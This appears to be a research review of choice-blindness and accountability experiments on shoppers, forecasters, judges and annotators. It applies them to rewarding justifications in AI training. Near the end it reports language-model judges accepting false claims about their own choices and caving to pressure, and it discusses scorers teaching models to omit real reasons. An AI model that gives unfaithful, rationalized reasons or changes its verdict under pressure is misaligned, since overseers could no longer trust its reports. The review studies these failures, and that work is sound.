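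The researchers counted hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives and pronouns. They also measured the complexity of the language and checked some of the signs that computer programs use to detect lies. Separately, they used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that represents the meaning of words by the words they appear with in a large body of text. This could have revealed differences they hadn't thought to count.

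Only two differences between real and swapped choices stood out, both in the longer explanations. People explaining a real choice used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). Neither difference appeared in the recordings from 2005, and neither would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for making more than 30 comparisons. The methods could find differences, since the word counts alone revealed more than twenty between men and women.

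The similarity between real and invented explanations tempted Johansson and colleagues to draw a radical conclusion, that people may also be inventing their explanations of real choices. Moore and Haggard drew a similar inference in a published commentary but doubted that it extended far beyond the experiment. In reply, Johansson and colleagues claimed only that people may sometimes confabulate explanations of some decisions. The data support only this weaker claim, because similar language doesn't imply a similar origin. A witness who remembers an event and one who has mistakenly reconstructed it may use the same kinds of words. The similarity does mean that a listener has little chance of telling real explanations from invented ones by how they sound.

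### Jam, tea, morals and votes

Moore and Haggard also argued that choosing between strangers' faces is unimportant, and that a participant who suspected a swap might not want to tell the experimenter. They suggested testing decisions people care about, such as moral ones.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, used the method in a Swedish supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams and two teas. The experimenters had glued pairs of containers together bottom to bottom, with a lid at each end and a different product in each half. After the first tasting, an experimenter quietly turned a jar over while closing it. When the shopper later tasted the supposedly preferred jam again and explained the choice, it was actually the other jam. The experimenters swapped the teas in the same way, but shoppers smelled them instead of tasting them. Each shopper had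 only one pair swapped, either the jams or the teas.

Shoppers noticed about 14% of the swaps immediately. The share rose to about a third when the researchers also counted shoppers who later claimed to have noticed or who remarked that the sample seemed stronger, weaker or sweeter the second time. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps. Shoppers who did not notice a swap were as confident in their choice as those who received the jam or tea they had picked.

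Half the shoppers knew they would take home whichever product they chose. The researchers expected this to make them more attentive, but it made no difference for jam, and for tea the shoppers expecting a gift noticed fewer swaps (19.6% against 46.3%). Because this effect appeared for only one product and ran against the prediction, it is weak evidence that rewards make people less attentive. A free packet of tea is also a small reward, so the experiment doesn't show what people would notice if the choice mattered more.

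The same group then studied opinions. *Choice Blindness*, the researchers' summary of their work, reports that they found the effect in moral judgments about hotly debated topics and used it to influence voting intentions a week before the 2010 Swedish election. In these studies, they gave participants false feedback about their own survey answers, presenting them with views they had not expressed. Experimenters have since swapped many other kinds of choice, including people's and models' judgments of AI answers.

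Some of the effects outlast the conversation. According to the same summary, people who accept a swapped face tend to prefer it in later choices, and a 2018 paper listed in the Choice Blindness Lab's *Publications* reports lasting changes in political attitudes after false feedback and confabulation. This resembles what Cushman's theory predicts, since people may come to hold a view after arguing for it. It also makes it harder to call the reasons false, because someone who now favours a policy and finds their own argument for it convincing may be describing their current view accurately, even though they are wrong about what they thought before.

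### Noticing without saying so

A participant who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. In 2006 Johansson and colleagues thought this unlikely, because many of the nearly 500 people they had tested by then were astonished to learn of the swaps. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this possibility directly with 64 participants in two experiments. They made the swaps on a computer instead of with a card trick and measured participants' pupils, which widen when something surprises them.

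In the first experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the picture they thought had received the higher rating for beauty. Eight times, the computer then showed the picture they had rejected as if it were their choice. The picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before they had to explain their choice. Nobody told them to watch for errors. At the end, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything special, revealed the swaps, and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30.

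Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time. Of the swaps they didn't object to, they later identified 83.3% (115 of 138). They rarely picked out a pair the computer hadn't swapped, so they weren't just ticking most of the sheet. The first swap is the most useful comparison with the card trick, because no earlier swap could have made people suspicious. Only 10 of the 41 participants objected to it when it happened, but 31 identified it afterwards.

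Ten participants never objected. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they had not chosen. One had responded to the first swaps by saying "Huh? I did not choose that", and then explained the choice anyway. People who objected to only some swaps often said they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

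The pupil measurements fit this account. Pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary picture, whether or not participants objected. The researchers could use the pupil measurements alone to tell swapped pictures from ordinary ones somewhat better than chance, but not to tell which swaps a person would mention.

#### Faces again

The second experiment had 23 participants and used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, like most of the earlier studies. Participants objected to 59.8% of the swaps, a similar share to the first experiment. But they later picked out only 29.4% of the swaps they had let pass (20 of 68), a far smaller share than in the first experiment, so they may really have missed more of them.

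However, the later test was seriously flawed for faces. Participants picked out only 52.7% of the swaps they had objected to aloud. They must have noticed those swaps, so the test evidently missed many that people had noticed but then forgotten or could no longer match to a face. The true share of silent detections could therefore be well above 29.4%. Participants' pupils also widened after swaps they neither mentioned nor remembered.

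Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not mention. The separate figures for photographs and faces are more informative, because the average depends heavily on the mix of the two and would be lower if the researchers had tested more people with faces.

#### How far the result reaches

The recall test could also overstate what people had noticed. Participants took it after learning about the swaps, so someone looking at a pair could think, "I would never have preferred that one", and correctly infer that the computer had switched it. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. But such inferences can't explain all the results, because 30 of the 41 participants in the first experiment mentioned the changed pictures before the researchers told them about the swaps.

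The groups were small, especially for the most important comparison. In the first experiment, only 11 people contributed usable pupil data for swaps they neither mentioned nor later picked out, and they had just 16 such swaps between them. Their pupils widened only slightly more than usual, and so few cases can't show whether the difference was real. Even a real difference wouldn't prove conscious knowledge. In an earlier eye-tracking study that Grassi and colleagues discuss, Pärnamets and colleagues also found wider pupils after swaps that people accepted, but attributed them to mental effort by people who remained unaware of the change. Grassi and colleagues argue against that interpretation mainly from what participants remembered and said.

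The results may not carry over fully to the card trick. When a screen shows the wrong picture, people can easily blame a computer fault or a mistaken keypress. A photograph that slides across the table from where they pointed is better evidence that they chose it, and might persuade them that they misremembered. Participants in the 2005 experiment also met three swaps rather than eight, and hardly any of those who had kept silent reported something odd at the first opportunity. On the other hand, complaining about a card means accusing the person across the table of a trick, which might keep people quiet. Grassi and colleagues have shown that silence is unreliable evidence of blindness, but not how many people in the card experiment knew about the swaps.

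### What the explanations could mean

A listener who believed the explanations of swapped choices would usually have been misled about the original choice, whether or not the speakers knew better. Fluency and confidence are therefore poor evidence that an explanation gives the real cause of a decision. It is much less clear from the experiments whether the speakers themselves knew the cause.

#### No access to one's reasons

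Nisbett and Wilson argue that people cannot observe why they choose, so they offer a plausible theory instead. If they are right, asking people to be more honest won't make their explanations more accurate, because they are already sincere.

The stockings and word-pair experiments support this reading more directly than choice blindness does. The shoppers knew which stockings they had chosen but failed to identify an influence on the choice. Participants who miss a swap in a choice blindness experiment are wrong about what they chose. Someone who thinks they picked the dark-haired woman will look for what they liked about her, but they might have known a few seconds earlier why they preferred the blonde.

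People can also make the opposite mistake about their choice. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they reached it through an incorrect action. Silent compliance can't explain this, because these people did object. Apparently people work out what they chose partly from their own actions. The error then changed their later preferences.

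#### A change of preference

Participants may instead have changed their minds when they saw the other option. Many choices in these experiments were close. Some participants in Grassi and colleagues' study described theirs as a coin toss, or said that the pictures had looked alike but this one now seemed more vivid. In both of their experiments, people objected less often when they had been less confident in their choice. A participant who comes to prefer the new picture and explains its appeal is answering a slightly different question from the one the experimenter asked, but may be accurately describing a preference formed seconds earlier.

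People's later choices of the swapped face fit this reading, although Grassi and colleagues cite two studies as exceptions. Evidence that people hold on to choices they care about also fits it. In studies that Grassi and colleagues review, children detected about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and people noticed nearly all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. People were also more likely to notice changes to opinions they held strongly.

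Philosophers disagree about whether someone who changes their mind in this way is aware of doing so. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett propose that participants in choice blindness experiments change their choice without realizing it. Grassi and colleagues reply that their participants usually knew, since they could identify the swaps later even when they had been unsure of the original choice. The disagreement matters for self-knowledge because a person who knowingly changes their mind can still say why they made the first choice, while one who doesn't notice the change will give their reasons for the new choice as if they had been the reasons for the first.

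#### Silent compliance

The participants who thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment seem to have known which picture they had chosen, and to have given reasons for choosing the other one because the experimenter asked. They were rationalizing on request, well enough to pass for people describing a real choice. They weren't confabulating in the strict sense, because they didn't believe their explanations. They weren't clearly lying either, if they thought the experimenter knew about the switch and wanted to hear a case for the picture on the screen.

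If most silent participants notice the wrong picture but are reluctant to complain, an easier way to object should lead many more of them to do so. Most computerized experiments already let participants correct the displayed choice by pressing a button, and Grassi and colleagues report rates of objection similar to those in several such studies. Reluctance to complain is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although someone who thinks the wrong picture is intentional has no reason to press the button.

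These readings can each be true of different people, or of the same person at different times, and they call for different remedies. An adviser who complies silently could give the real reason for refusing a loan if the bank made it safe to do so. An adviser who has changed their mind could do the same if the bank recorded their reasons before anyone challenged the decision. An adviser who never knew the real reason couldn't give it, so the bank would have to look for it in the pattern of decisions, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the stockings.

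## Experiments on people who must justify their decisions

Unlike the people who explained their choice of stockings or faces, a loan adviser with a bonus at stake loses money if the explanation is poor, and usually knows before deciding that somebody will read it. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself "accountability". It is the nearest human equivalent of a justification reward, and experimenters have imposed it on students, forecasters and serving judges to see how it changes their decisions.

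### Answering for the process or the outcome

Under process accountability, people must explain how they reached a decision, and a sound decision that turns out badly does not count against them. A bank uses this approach when it grades its advisers' letters. Under outcome accountability, only the result counts, as when a bank pays its advisers for every loan repaid. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note that most organizations mix the two and argue about the proportions. Supporters of process accountability think it unfair to reward luck, while supporters of outcome accountability fear that employees will follow approved procedures as a ritual and cite them as an excuse when things go wrong.

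Laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability. In the studies that Patil and colleagues review, it made people less inclined to keep putting money into failing projects and led them to search for information more thoroughly. It also made their probability estimates better calibrated, so that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time.

These benefits depend heavily on the kind of accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) proposed a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that conditions are favourable when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and don't feel pressure to defend something they have already said or done. He added that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

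A bank adviser who knows that the manager dislikes lending to restaurants can please the manager by refusing a restaurant's loan without thinking about the file. Tetlock calls this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. An adviser who doesn't know the manager's views can't use this shortcut, and has to imagine different objections and check whether the decision survives them. Tetlock calls this pre-emptive self-criticism. But if the manager asks for reasons after the adviser has already refused the loan, the objections come too late to improve the decision, and the adviser puts effort into answering them.

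Patil and colleagues point out that experimenters have usually kept the audience's standards vague on purpose, whereas most organizations tell their staff what counts as a good procedure. Employees who know the standard may conform to it even when it is bad. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study, provides some evidence of this from outside the usual student samples. Staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and accountability sometimes led them to emphasize the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate.

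A second complaint is that the experimenters treated the two groups differently. People under process accountability typically expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel that their views mattered, while people under outcome accountability often just received a bonus for correct answers. Some of the advantage of process accountability could therefore come from feeling respected. Even small changes in wording might matter, such as asking people to help the experimenter understand their view instead of telling them to defend it.

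The condition that the audience's views be unknown is particularly hard to meet in training. Every reward carries some information about what the scorer likes, so after many thousands of rewards, a model is no longer answering to an audience whose views are unknown. A bank could delay the same problem by changing its reviewers often, but its advisers would eventually learn what the reviewers had in common.

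### Choosing what others will not criticize

People may look for a safe choice instead of a good one, even with an unknown audience. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) asked 372 marketing students to choose between products, each described by two attributes such as price and quality. Simonson promised some students that their choices would stay confidential. The others had to put their names on the questionnaire, and expected their classmates to evaluate their choices and perhaps ask for a justification.

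Some of the choices tested the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Suppose a shopper is undecided between a six-pack of beer at $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and one at $2.80 with a rating of 75. Adding a third beer, also rated 75 but priced at $3.10, gives the shopper something to say in favour of the $2.80 beer, which is the same quality for less money. But it doesn't help the shopper decide whether ten points of quality are worth 90 cents. A third beer rated 65 and priced at $2.20 would favour the $1.90 beer in the same way.

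Each figure in the table gives the size of the effect, measured as the share of students who chose a product when the third option made it look better, minus the share who chose it when the third option made its rival look better.

| Product | Choices confidential | Students expected to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Beer at $1.90 | 16 points | 33 points |
| Beer at $2.80 | 10 points | 34 points |
| Car with the smoother ride | 30 points | 48 points |
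| Car with the better mileage | 38 points | 49 points |

An option that should have been irrelevant swayed both groups, and it had a larger effect on the students who expected to justify their choices. Simonson also fitted a statistical model that allowed for how much each student cared about each attribute. In this model, being better than an inferior option multiplied a product's odds of being chosen over its rival by e^1.17, or about 3.2, when choices were confidential, and by e^(1.17 + 0.44), or about 5, when students expected to justify them. The pressure to justify was fairly light. When asked how likely they were to have to justify their choices to the class, students in the second group gave an average answer of 4.2 out of 10, against 2.2 in the confidential group.

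The results for the compromise effect, people's tendency to favour a middle option, were less clear. A product's share was on average 17.5 points higher when it was the middle option. In a pilot study with 147 students, the effect was significantly stronger among those who expected to justify their choices. In the main study, the difference between the two groups was only 2.6 points and could easily have been chance. Simonson suspects that students at two of the three universities didn't really expect to justify anything, and did find a significant difference at the third. But dividing up the results after a prediction has failed makes a chance finding more likely.

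Simonson then asked 100 other students to predict how a class would react to each choice. They expected a product that beat an inferior one to be easier to justify and to attract less criticism. They also expected middle options to attract less criticism, but not to be easier to justify. Some described people who always choose the middle as "wishy washy". An option can therefore appeal because it is unlikely to be criticised, even if it is no easier to justify. If a bank's reviewers look closely only at decisions that surprise them, an adviser may gain more from making unsurprising decisions than from writing good letters.

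Simonson had 23 graduate students think aloud while choosing. One, who had rated the importance of distance at 10 out of 10 and of variety at 4, was comparing three supermarkets and first picked A, the nearest. The student then noticed that C was both closer and better stocked than B, and switched to C. This was a poor reason, because whether C beats B has no bearing on whether it beats A. Yet it seems to have been the actual reason, since the comparison with B apparently did change the student's mind. The shoppers who chose stockings by position never mentioned position, perhaps because "it was on the right" doesn't sound like a reason, whereas "it is better than B" does.

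The attraction effect appeared even when choices were confidential, so an audience can't be its only cause. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, propose that people facing a difficult choice construct reasons to justify it to themselves as well as to others. On this view, an audience strengthens a habit people already have.

The effect may not extend far outside the laboratory. *The Limits of Attraction* lists only five studies that found it in choices that were not highly stylized. Someone buying a television usually looks at the picture on the screen instead of comparing two numbers for price and picture quality. Loan files are mostly numbers, so an adviser's choices may be closer to those on Simonson's questionnaire than to a shopper's.

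### Whether the task suits explicit reasons

An experienced adviser can judge a new application by weighing its features or by recalling similar applicants and how they turned out. Weighing features is much easier to explain. If having to justify a judgment pushes people toward that method, justification should help when each feature counts separately and might hurt when the features interact.

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) tested part of this idea in three experiments, which Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) describe in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. When the right answer was a weighted sum of the features, people accountable for their process were more accurate than people accountable for their outcomes. They did better because they applied a rule more consistently, notably those who scored low on a scale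 of rational thinking. Process accountability had no such advantage on a task where the features combined in a more complicated way, though accounts of that result differ. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the two groups were equally accurate, while Patil and colleagues write that outcome accountability improved performance.

Hoffmann and colleagues ran two experiments of their own, comparing people who had to justify their judgments with people who did not. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous various cartoon bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from four features such as the length of their legs. In the first experiment, with 144 people, the features x₁ to x₄ interacted:

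y = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5

In the second, with 110 people, each feature counted separately:

y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

Participants never saw the formulas. They made 250 practice estimates and learned the right answer after each one, then judged 15 new bugs four times without feedback. The justification group also had to explain 20 of the practice estimates, without knowing beforehand which ones. Each explanation had to let someone else make the same estimate, but could not include the number. In the first experiment, the closer another person came to a participant's estimate using the explanation, the better that participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher.

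This reward is unusual because it depends on whether an explanation predicts the judgment, not on whether a reader approves of the explanation. It comes closer to rewarding faithfulness than a grade for good reasons would. But it could still reward an unfaithful explanation, since someone who guessed could write that the bug was among the most poisonous, and a reader would arrive at a number close to the guess.

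Having to justify estimates made no detectable difference to their accuracy. When the features interacted, the average error on the new bugs was 6.2 points for people who had justified their estimates and 5.5 for those who had not. When the features counted separately, the averages were 6.2 and 5.8. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured "no effect" by more than 5 to 1 in the first experiment and "no improvement" by about 11 to 1 in the second. Justification also did not change how people made their estimates. In the first experiment, the researchers' models classified 24 of the 49 people who justified their estimates as relying on remembered cases, compared with 27 of the 48 who did nothing extra.

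People became slightly less confident immediately after justifying an estimate. But those who gave fuller explanations were no more accurate, with correlations between explanation quality and error of −0.03 and −0.16. Rewarding the most informative explanations would therefore not have selected the best judges of bugs.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest why their results differ from the earlier ones. De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with outcome accountability, so the difference they found could mean that outcome accountability made people perform worse. Or giving 20 explanations over 250 estimates may not have been enough to change anyone's method. Everyone in the new experiments also earned points for accuracy, which may have given even the comparison group a form of outcome accountability.

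### A tournament that graded justifications

Most experiments on accountability last an hour or so, which gives people little time to learn what earns a good mark. Participants in a forecasting tournament had ten months, from August 2014 to June 2015. The tournament was sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, an American government agency. Its main experiment had 1,850 volunteers, most of them highly educated. They could give probability estimates for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could write justifications and revise their estimates at any time.

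All the volunteers received the same training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability:

- Outcome accountability scored only the accuracy of their forecasts.
- Process accountability ignored accuracy. Half the score came from other trained forecasters, who rated the justifications for usefulness and for how well they applied the training. The other half came from habits that had gone along with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and following links to news stories.
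- Hybrid accountability gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

B = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives 75% to an event that happens scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. Lower scores are better.

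The researchers also recorded how often reading a justification led another forecaster to revise an estimate. The accuracy figures in the table are for each group's average forecast.

| Accountability | Brier score | Readings that led to a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The group scored on justifications but not accuracy wrote the most persuasive justifications and made the least accurate forecasts. Among individual forecasters, the difference in accuracy was small, about 0.018 on the Brier score. It was larger for questions later in the season, as one would expect if people gradually learned from the feedback they received.

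The process group's justifications persuaded more people without misleading them more. When readers revised an estimate, they moved closer to the truth 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the justification. The forecasters in the process group apparently passed on useful information and did not merely sound convincing, although they made slightly worse use of information themselves.

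The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding justifications. Activity made up half of the process score, and the process group learned how questions turned out but did not receive detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. Either difference could explain some of the gap. A group with no accountability had a much worse average forecast, at 0.41, but the researchers had recruited its members differently and given them no training.

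The hybrid group is the more relevant comparison for a justification reward, because developers who score a model's reasons usually score its answers too. Individual hybrid forecasters were nearly as persuasive as the process group and about as accurate as those scored on accuracy alone, so adding a reward for justifications reduced accuracy little, if at all. But forecasters had no forbidden shortcut to hide, such as using an applicant's address. They could openly mention anything that helped them predict an event.

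### Judges who write their reasons first

Judges have reason to hide some influences on their decisions, because the law forbids them to decide a case on whether they like the defendant. Liu's *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018) reports three experiments with serving Chinese judges. In the first, Liu gave judges a reason to dislike a defendant that was irrelevant to the case. Judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it than judges who decided straight away.

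This seems to be what supporters of justification hope for, but in Liu's second experiment, making judges pause to deliberate reduced the bias in a similar way. Writing reasons may therefore help mainly by giving judges time to think. The judges could have spent the pause working out arguments in their heads, so reasons may still matter, but the result suggests that they can be useful even if nobody reads them.

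In the third experiment, Liu examined what happens when someone else writes the reasons, as law clerks often do for judges. Delegating the writing reinforced the bias. A judge who has to write the reasons may discover that the case against the defendant is weaker than it seemed, and can still change the decision, whereas a clerk who is given the decision only has to find support for it. The same could happen at a bank where advisers make the decisions and an assistant writes the letters. The assistant might report in good faith that the income was irregular without knowing why the adviser made the decision.

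Having judges write first controls when they record a decision, but a judge who dislikes a defendant on sight may have privately decided before writing anything. The procedure still worked to some extent, which suggests either that some judges had not yet made up their minds or that writing could change their minds.

#### Biases that reasons do not reach

Having to give reasons may also reduce some biases but not others. American federal agencies have had to explain their regulations since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and later presidents required them to compare the costs and benefits of major ones. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, tested simple versions of both duties on a nationally representative sample of ordinary citizens. Their results are only indirect evidence about officials, who have more expertise and face much more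 demanding procedures.

One experiment tested partisan bias by telling people which party a policy came from. Giving reasons barely reduced people's preference for their own party's policy. Comparing costs and benefits reduced it significantly but did not remove it. The reduction seemed to come from attempting the comparison rather than from doing it correctly.

Chen and Libgober found that requiring people to give reasons significantly reduced scope insensitivity, the tendency to pay too little attention to the size of a benefit or cost. Cost-benefit analysis did not significantly reduce it, although they could not be sure that one method worked better than the other. A third bias is responding differently to the same policy when it is described in terms of gains or losses. Cost-benefit analysis did relatively little to reduce this bias unless people also gave reasons.

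Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure corrects a bias only if it interrupts the thinking that causes the bias. Partisanship affects how people weigh evidence, so someone asked for reasons can sincerely give the ones that already seemed strong, as with motivated reasoning in general. Filling in both sides of a balance sheet at least requires people to consider something on the other side.

#### What counts as a better ruling

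A better decision is harder to define when a legal rule leads to an unjust result than when a judge is swayed by dislike. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, note that earlier research had examined whether giving reasons reduces judges' biases, but not whether it affects their willingness to depart from a rule that leads to an unjust result. Their four experiments address that question, including whether an earlier ruling that bent or followed the rule influences the next one.

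People expect judges to follow legal rules more closely when they must write down their reasons, partly because others can hold them to what they write. If so, being easy to defend could become the actual reason for a decision, since "the statute requires it" is easier to defend than a sense that the result would be unfair. People who value predictable law would welcome that, but those who value fairness in each case might not, even if every written reason were sincere.

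### Reasons that leave out the main influence

When an improper factor does sway a judge, the ruling still has to contain legal reasons. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, used further experiments with serving Chinese judges to find out where those reasons come from. They first confirmed that factors outside the law could influence the judges' decisions. They then identified several ways in which judges made the law fit:

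- interpreting a legal standard or concept to suit the decision
- finding that a law did or did not apply
- finding that one event did or did not cause another, or that someone could or could not have foreseen it
- drawing different conclusions from the same facts

For example, a judge who dislikes a driver might find that the driver should have foreseen an accident, while a judge who likes the driver might find that nobody could have. Either ruling would look normal to an appeal court, because judges reasonably disagree about foreseeability.

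Liu and Li's results cast doubt on the idea that requiring fuller reasons makes judges trustworthy. An appeal court that demanded more detail about foreseeability would get it, but the detail wouldn't reveal the bias. To detect that, the court would have to compare rulings on the same facts with the improper factor changed, and normally only an experimenter can arrange such a comparison.

#### The precedent that judges do not cite

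Judges may also conceal an influence that most people would consider respectable. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier rulings as the basis for a judgment, apart from a few officially selected cases. In a 2004 survey of 130 judges in Guangdong Province, 52.3% said that earlier cases barely influenced their decisions, and another 9.8% said that earlier cases had no influence. In *Precedents and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) tested whether judges' behaviour matched these claims.

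In the experiment, 48 judges decided an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. They had to determine whether a general who had supplied an army that committed atrocities could be guilty of aiding its crimes if he had not directed his help specifically at them. The judges had 50 minutes to read the documents on a computer, reach a decision and write a short summary of their reasons. Only one had any previous knowledge of international criminal law. Each judge's file contained one of three earlier rulings, chosen at random. One strongly favoured the general, one weakly favoured him and one weakly went against him.

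Of the judges who received the strongly favourable ruling, 60% overturned the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% in the other two groups. The computer recorded which pages the judges viewed. They spent 13% of their time on the earlier ruling and 4% on the statute, and 68% opened the ruling first. But only 29% of the 48 judges mentioned the earlier ruling in their reasons. This figure is an acknowledgement rate, the share of responses that name a given factor.

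The earlier ruling was clearly a real reason for the group's decisions, although the size of its effect is uncertain because each group had about 16 judges. As with the stockings, the averages don't show which individuals it influenced, so it may not have influenced some of the judges who didn't mention it.

The omission is also ambiguous. A judge might have found the earlier ruling's argument convincing and then given that argument as a reason. The written reason would then be part of what moved the judge, and only its source would be missing. Another judge might have followed the ruling because of its authority and then found an argument to give instead, which would be rationalization. Liu and colleagues measured how often judges mentioned the ruling, which can't distinguish these cases.

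The experiment nevertheless illustrates how people leave out true reasons that their audience does not accept. These judges had no personal bias to hide, and in many countries they would have cited the ruling with pride, but their training had taught them to leave such reasons out of a judgment. A scorer who marks down every mention of a forbidden factor similarly teaches a model to leave that factor out of its stated reasons.

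### Better decisions and truer reasons

The experiments in which justification helped differ in too many ways for their common features to be conclusive, but some comparisons are more useful than others. Liu's are the best guide to when the reasons should be written and who should write them, because Liu changed both directly among people who judge cases for a living. They favour having the decision-maker work through the reasons before deciding. They don't show whether an adviser who wrote hundreds of such letters for a bonus would keep thinking while writing or would soon rely on stock phrases.

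The evidence on audiences is harder to reconcile. Simonson's students did not know their classmates' views, which according to Tetlock should have made them more self-critical. They did spend slightly longer on the questionnaire, 25.7 minutes against 23, but an irrelevant option still influenced their choices. Simonson concluded that more complex thinking need not lead to better decisions. This may be because imagining a critic's objections can expose a mistake when a question has a right answer, but can only show which choice the critic would dislike when the question is a matter of taste. Lending involves both kinds of question, since whether an applicant will repay is a matter of fact, but how much risk the bank should accept is not.

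Nearly all these researchers measured the quality of decisions, and few checked whether the stated reasons had caused them. We can still learn something about reasons from a change in decisions. If writing before deciding stops dislike from influencing a judge, dislike is no longer an actual reason, and a ruling that doesn't mention it leaves nothing out. The justification gap has narrowed because the decision changed, even if the judge's wording is the same as before. That is better than a frank admission of bias, at least for the defendant. But it doesn't show that the judge decided for the legal reasons in the ruling, because removing one influence doesn't identify the others.

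Liu, Klöhn and Spamann came closer to testing the reasons themselves, because they changed a suspected influence and then looked for it in what the judges wrote. But all their judges had to give reasons, so the experiment can't show what effect that requirement had. Testing that would require varying both the influence and the pressure to justify decisions. For example, a bank could give two groups of advisers the same files, with the addresses swapped between otherwise identical applicants, and have both groups explain their decisions in letters, but tell only one group beforehand that reviewers would mark the letters. If the address affected fewer decisions in the group that expected marks, the marking would have made the advisers' reasons more genuine. If it affected just as many, and the letters were only better written and mentioned the address less often, the marking would have made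 the advisers better at rationalizing.

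## Experiments on those who score the justifications

Marking advisers' letters can improve the advisers' decisions only if the reviewers can tell good reasons from bad ones. When developers train a language model, the reviewers are usually paid annotators, who compare pairs of answers, or other models. These models have either learned from annotators' choices or been instructed to judge.

### Annotators who defend the wrong answer

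Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the choice blindness method on annotators. Fifty people recruited online each saw 20 prompts with two AI answers per prompt and picked the better one. For ten of these pairs, they then had to justify their choice on a new page, which showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one". On four of those ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

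The annotators objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One annotator had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu sorted the justifications by the answer they described:

| Justification | Share of 200 swaps |
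|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% |
| Described the answer the annotator had chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the answer on the page | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

The 21% who described the answer on the page were the only ones who clearly gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The exact shares are uncertain because language models first sorted the justifications, and a second round of checks moved 13 of them to another category.

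Some silent annotators may have noticed the swap, as many of Grassi and colleagues' participants did. Nine of Wu's annotators never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. If most of the others also noticed, the experiment would be evidence of reluctance to complain rather than poor self-knowledge. But Wu points out that the training data would be the same either way, because annotation platforms record only what people submit.

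The 91% result shows that asking people to explain a recorded choice is a poor way to catch errors in the record. It doesn't estimate how many training labels are wrong, because real platforms don't deliberately swap answers and the annotators' original clicks recorded their real choices. A better sign of unreliable labels is that Wu's annotators agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

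### Models told they chose the other answer

Wu also tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 pairs of answers each. After a model had picked an answer and given its reasons, Wu calmly replied as if the model had picked the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim about their choice at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

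A model can correct the statement by rereading its own earlier reply, so Wu repeated the test with models that had given a letter but no reasons. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Wu had already removed its hidden reasoning trace, so only the letter remained of its first judgment. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and six still corrected nearly every false statement. Wu concludes that models detect the error by matching text. This explanation fits the four models well, but the six may have compared the two answers again and reached the same verdict.

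Open pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told models which answer they had chosen, but added that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. The thirteen models that received this test without a coding error gave way at a median rate of 91.4%. A judge that gives way may still be able to identify its first choice, but its scores are of little use if they depend on the latest message it received.

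### Wrong labels that barely affect accuracy

Annotators' choices usually reach a model through a reward model, which learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

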